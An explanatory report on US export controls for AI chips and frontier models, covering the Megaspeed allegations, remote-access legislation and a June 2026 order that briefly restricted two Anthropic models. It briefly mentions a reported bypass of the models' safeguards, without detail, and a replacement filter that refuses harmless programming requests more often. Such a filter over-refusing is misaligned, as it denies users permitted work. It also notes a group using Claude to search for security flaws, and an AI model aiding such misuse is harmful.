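The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that American officials suspect of passing them to China. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* made the unproven allegation that Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China.

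Megaspeed could generally rent chips held in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers legally until November, but sending them to China without a licence was illegal. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, it also needed a licence to buy them, under the 2023 requirement that BIS confirmed in May. A figure for "sales to China" may combine rentals, diverted chips and purchases by companies with Chinese parents, which call for different remedies. The new rule covers renting, while diversion was already illegal and needs better enforcement.

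Exporters have to check their customers, and the Megaspeed case raised questions about how well those checks work. In 2025, The New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted. An investigation does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips or that Nvidia failed to check its customer.

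Nvidia's board then created a committee for national security policy, export controls and trade risk, Technopolis News reports. Harvey Jones, its new chair, spoke of a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Jones flatly rejected Huang's offer to return, according to a headline in Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). But Huang was chief executive again by 3 December, when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee.

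Senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China, and asked why the government had allowed them. Other lawmakers also accused him of lying, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

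Huang acknowledged at the hearing that chips are being smuggled into China. This was a considerable change from May 2025, when he told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. His acknowledgment ends the argument over whether smuggling happens, but it is still unclear how many chips have crossed the border and what Nvidia knew about them. Scott's demand for documents may help answer those questions.

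### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the November rule. The bill, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *house passes remote access security act* lists its Senate sponsors as the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

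The bill would still matter after BIS's November rule, which regulates shipments of chips rather than their rental and so appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. The bill could let BIS stop this. It would also make the policy harder to reverse, since a later administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

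Two other bills, both of which Amodei supports, deal with direct sales. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machinery, which Chinese factories need to replace Nvidia's chips. The OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it reviews arms sales.

Some of these measures could pass as part of a larger package, such as the annual defence policy bill. White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on export controls for that bill in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. The administration was therefore already considering new controls before Huang resigned. Time is short because any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

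### Whether Mythos influenced the rule

BIS gives hacking as one of its reasons for the November rule. It writes that rented computing power could help foreign militaries and intelligence services with "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", which is close to what Patel feared. The other dangers it lists include weapons of mass destruction, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

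The rule's summary and statement of purpose do not name Claude Mythos Preview, and neither do the BIS press release or Moolenaar's statement. The press release attributes the rule to the growth of cloud computing, which has made it easier to use American chips remotely.

Other causes explain the timing better. The House voted to regulate remote access three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Information reported that the Commerce Department was finishing a "long-awaited" rule and could use it to answer criticism of its performance. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. Mythos may have made officials more worried about what Chinese developers could do with rented chips, but the public record doesn't show that it changed the rule.

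## When Washington restricted the model itself

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everybody that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. Unlike earlier controls on the chips that foreign developers could use to build models, these limited who could use a finished American model.

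The order covered only the two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but that Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners had.

### The letter of 12 June

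Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually accompanies a rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says BIS had sent Nvidia such letters as recently as 2025 about products bound for China.

The order to Anthropic applied to foreign nationals of every country, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, which made it much broader than a ban on sales to China. Export law allows this through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country.

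Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

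Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing members could keep using Mythos Preview. A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos still had it. The EU agency ENISA had lost its access. The order would explain that loss if ENISA had been using Mythos 5, but not if it had been using Mythos Preview.

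### Safeguards, or China?

The government's public explanation was about Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning.

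Anthropic said the bypass was minor because weaker models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same results. If Anthropic is right, the order could not have kept these results from Chinese hackers, who could get them from Kimi.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had outside support. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

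Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the safeguards, unless officials considered the model too dangerous even with very good safeguards.

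Lutnick also wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. He did not claim that any had done so. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

On 13 June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a stronger allegation from one unnamed person, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls. Anthropic's published statements of 12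 and 30 June do not mention China.

The spokesperson denied that officials had raised the subject, but did not deny that a Chinese group had gained access. Officials may have had intelligence that they chose not to share. But the allegation fits the order poorly. Albergotti describes Mythos as the model launched in April, which was Mythos Preview, and the order left that model running. If the group used Mythos 5, it must have gained access within three days of the release. Either is possible, but the allegation comes from a single anonymous source, has no public evidence behind it, and remains unconfirmed.

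### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

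Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so users still faced some disruption after the order ended.

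Companies still had no published test for when a model needs a licence. The January chip rule gives exact limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth, so Nvidia can tell in advance how BIS will treat a product, but an AI developer could not do the same after the June letter. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether other models, including ones anyone could download, had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

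An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly did not create mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies that did not take part now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Although the system is formally voluntary, companies that have seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight have a strong reason to cooperate.

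### Is using a model an export?

Fable 5 users send the model questions and receive answers, while its weights stay on the provider's servers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone the weights would probably count as releasing technology under export law, but treating an answer as a release of the model is a considerable stretch.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order also departed from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought the order's legal basis was at least superficially plausible.

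The government could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can use a model's answers to train an imitation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

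In November, BIS avoided the same doubt about rented chips by regulating their shipment. It can't do this with a model on American servers, because only questions and answers cross the border. To control such a model, BIS must either treat its use as an export or get new powers from Congress.

### What each control can stop

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. Smugglers get some chips past those checks, but moving enough to matter takes many shipments and a lot of money. A model's weights are far easier to move. If Mythos Preview takes up about 10 terabytes, a thief could carry a copy on one large hard drive.

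Someone in China could obtain a Mythos-level hacking tool in several ways, and the two kinds of control affect different ones:

| Route | Chip controls | Controls on American models |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Slow it down | No direct effect |
| Steal an American model's weights | Limit how many copies the thief can run | Make theft no harder |
| Imitate a model through its outputs | Some effect, since training takes compute | Can cut off the outputs |
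| Use a model through an account | No effect | Can block the account |
| Download a Chinese open model | Limit how many copies run | No effect |

Account use is the biggest gap in the chip controls. A hacker with a Claude account doesn't need any AI chips, because Anthropic's suppliers provide the chips that run Claude. In such cases, Patel's argument about limiting the number of AI hackers supports restricting accounts rather than chip sales.

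It is hard to know who holds an account. Officials could examine each of the roughly ten Chinese companies they had cleared to buy H200s, but Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic already bars use from within China, yet the Chinese-speaking group it reported in September still used Claude to look for flaws. Better checks on suspicious customers might have caught more such users than an order based on nationality, which applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer.

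One practical advantage of model controls is that the government can reverse them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening and restored it within three weeks, whereas Washington can't switch off an H200 after it reaches China. Model controls therefore suit short emergencies, such as when a developer needs time to repair a serious failure in its safeguards.

Restricting chips and restricting models also hurt different people. When Washington refuses to license a chip, the Chinese customer goes without and Nvidia loses a sale, though during a shortage it can usually find another buyer. The June order mostly hurt Americans and their allies, since Anthropic does not sell its models in China. Glasswing members lost little because they had received Mythos 5 only three days earlier and could keep using Mythos Preview, but Fable 5's users had to find another model without notice.

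### Allies look for alternatives

European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) found similar concern in India.

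Fortune (2026) reports that Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, called for South Korea to become as self-reliant as it could. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Using OpenAI would protect Japan from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from an order covering every American developer.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 in Beijing had launched products as alternatives to Anthropic's models. 360's products did not include a model as capable as Mythos, so its launch shows more about demand than about China's abilities.

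GLM-5.2 was a more serious competitor. Z.ai released it four days after the shutdown, and *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the restrictions as an opening for Chinese companies seeking customers abroad. A foreign hospital or bank that had just lost Fable 5 might accept weaker performance to get an open model that nobody could withdraw.

James (2026) reported in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open models and ran on Huawei's chips. This is close to Jensen Huang's warning in April that popular Chinese models could bring foreign customers to Chinese hardware. In this case, however, the pressure to switch came from a restriction on an American model, not from a refusal to sell chips. That pressure was probably small, because 18 days is too short for most organisations to rebuild their systems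 around a new supplier, and customers can run an open model on Nvidia's chips too.

### Whether model controls replace chip controls

Restricting models could make chip controls less necessary if Chinese developers progressed mainly through distillation. Cutting off their access to the outputs of American models would then slow them at no cost to Nvidia.

But the best Chinese developers can also make progress on their own, as GLM-5.3's results on exploits suggest. Restricting an American model then keeps its capabilities from Chinese hackers only until a Chinese company builds an equivalent. At the recent lag of four to seven months, Chinese equivalents of the models Anthropic released in June would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners after that would mostly deprive allied defenders of it.

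A government that wants to restrict its models therefore has more reason to control chips, because having less compute should delay China in building an equivalent model. Chip controls also need model controls, because otherwise a Chinese hacker can use American chips by opening an ordinary account with an American AI company. This doesn't mean either control must be as broad as the June order. Washington could let allies use the best models while companies check high-risk customers and watch for distillation. Foreign defenders would then have less reason to switch to Chinese models.
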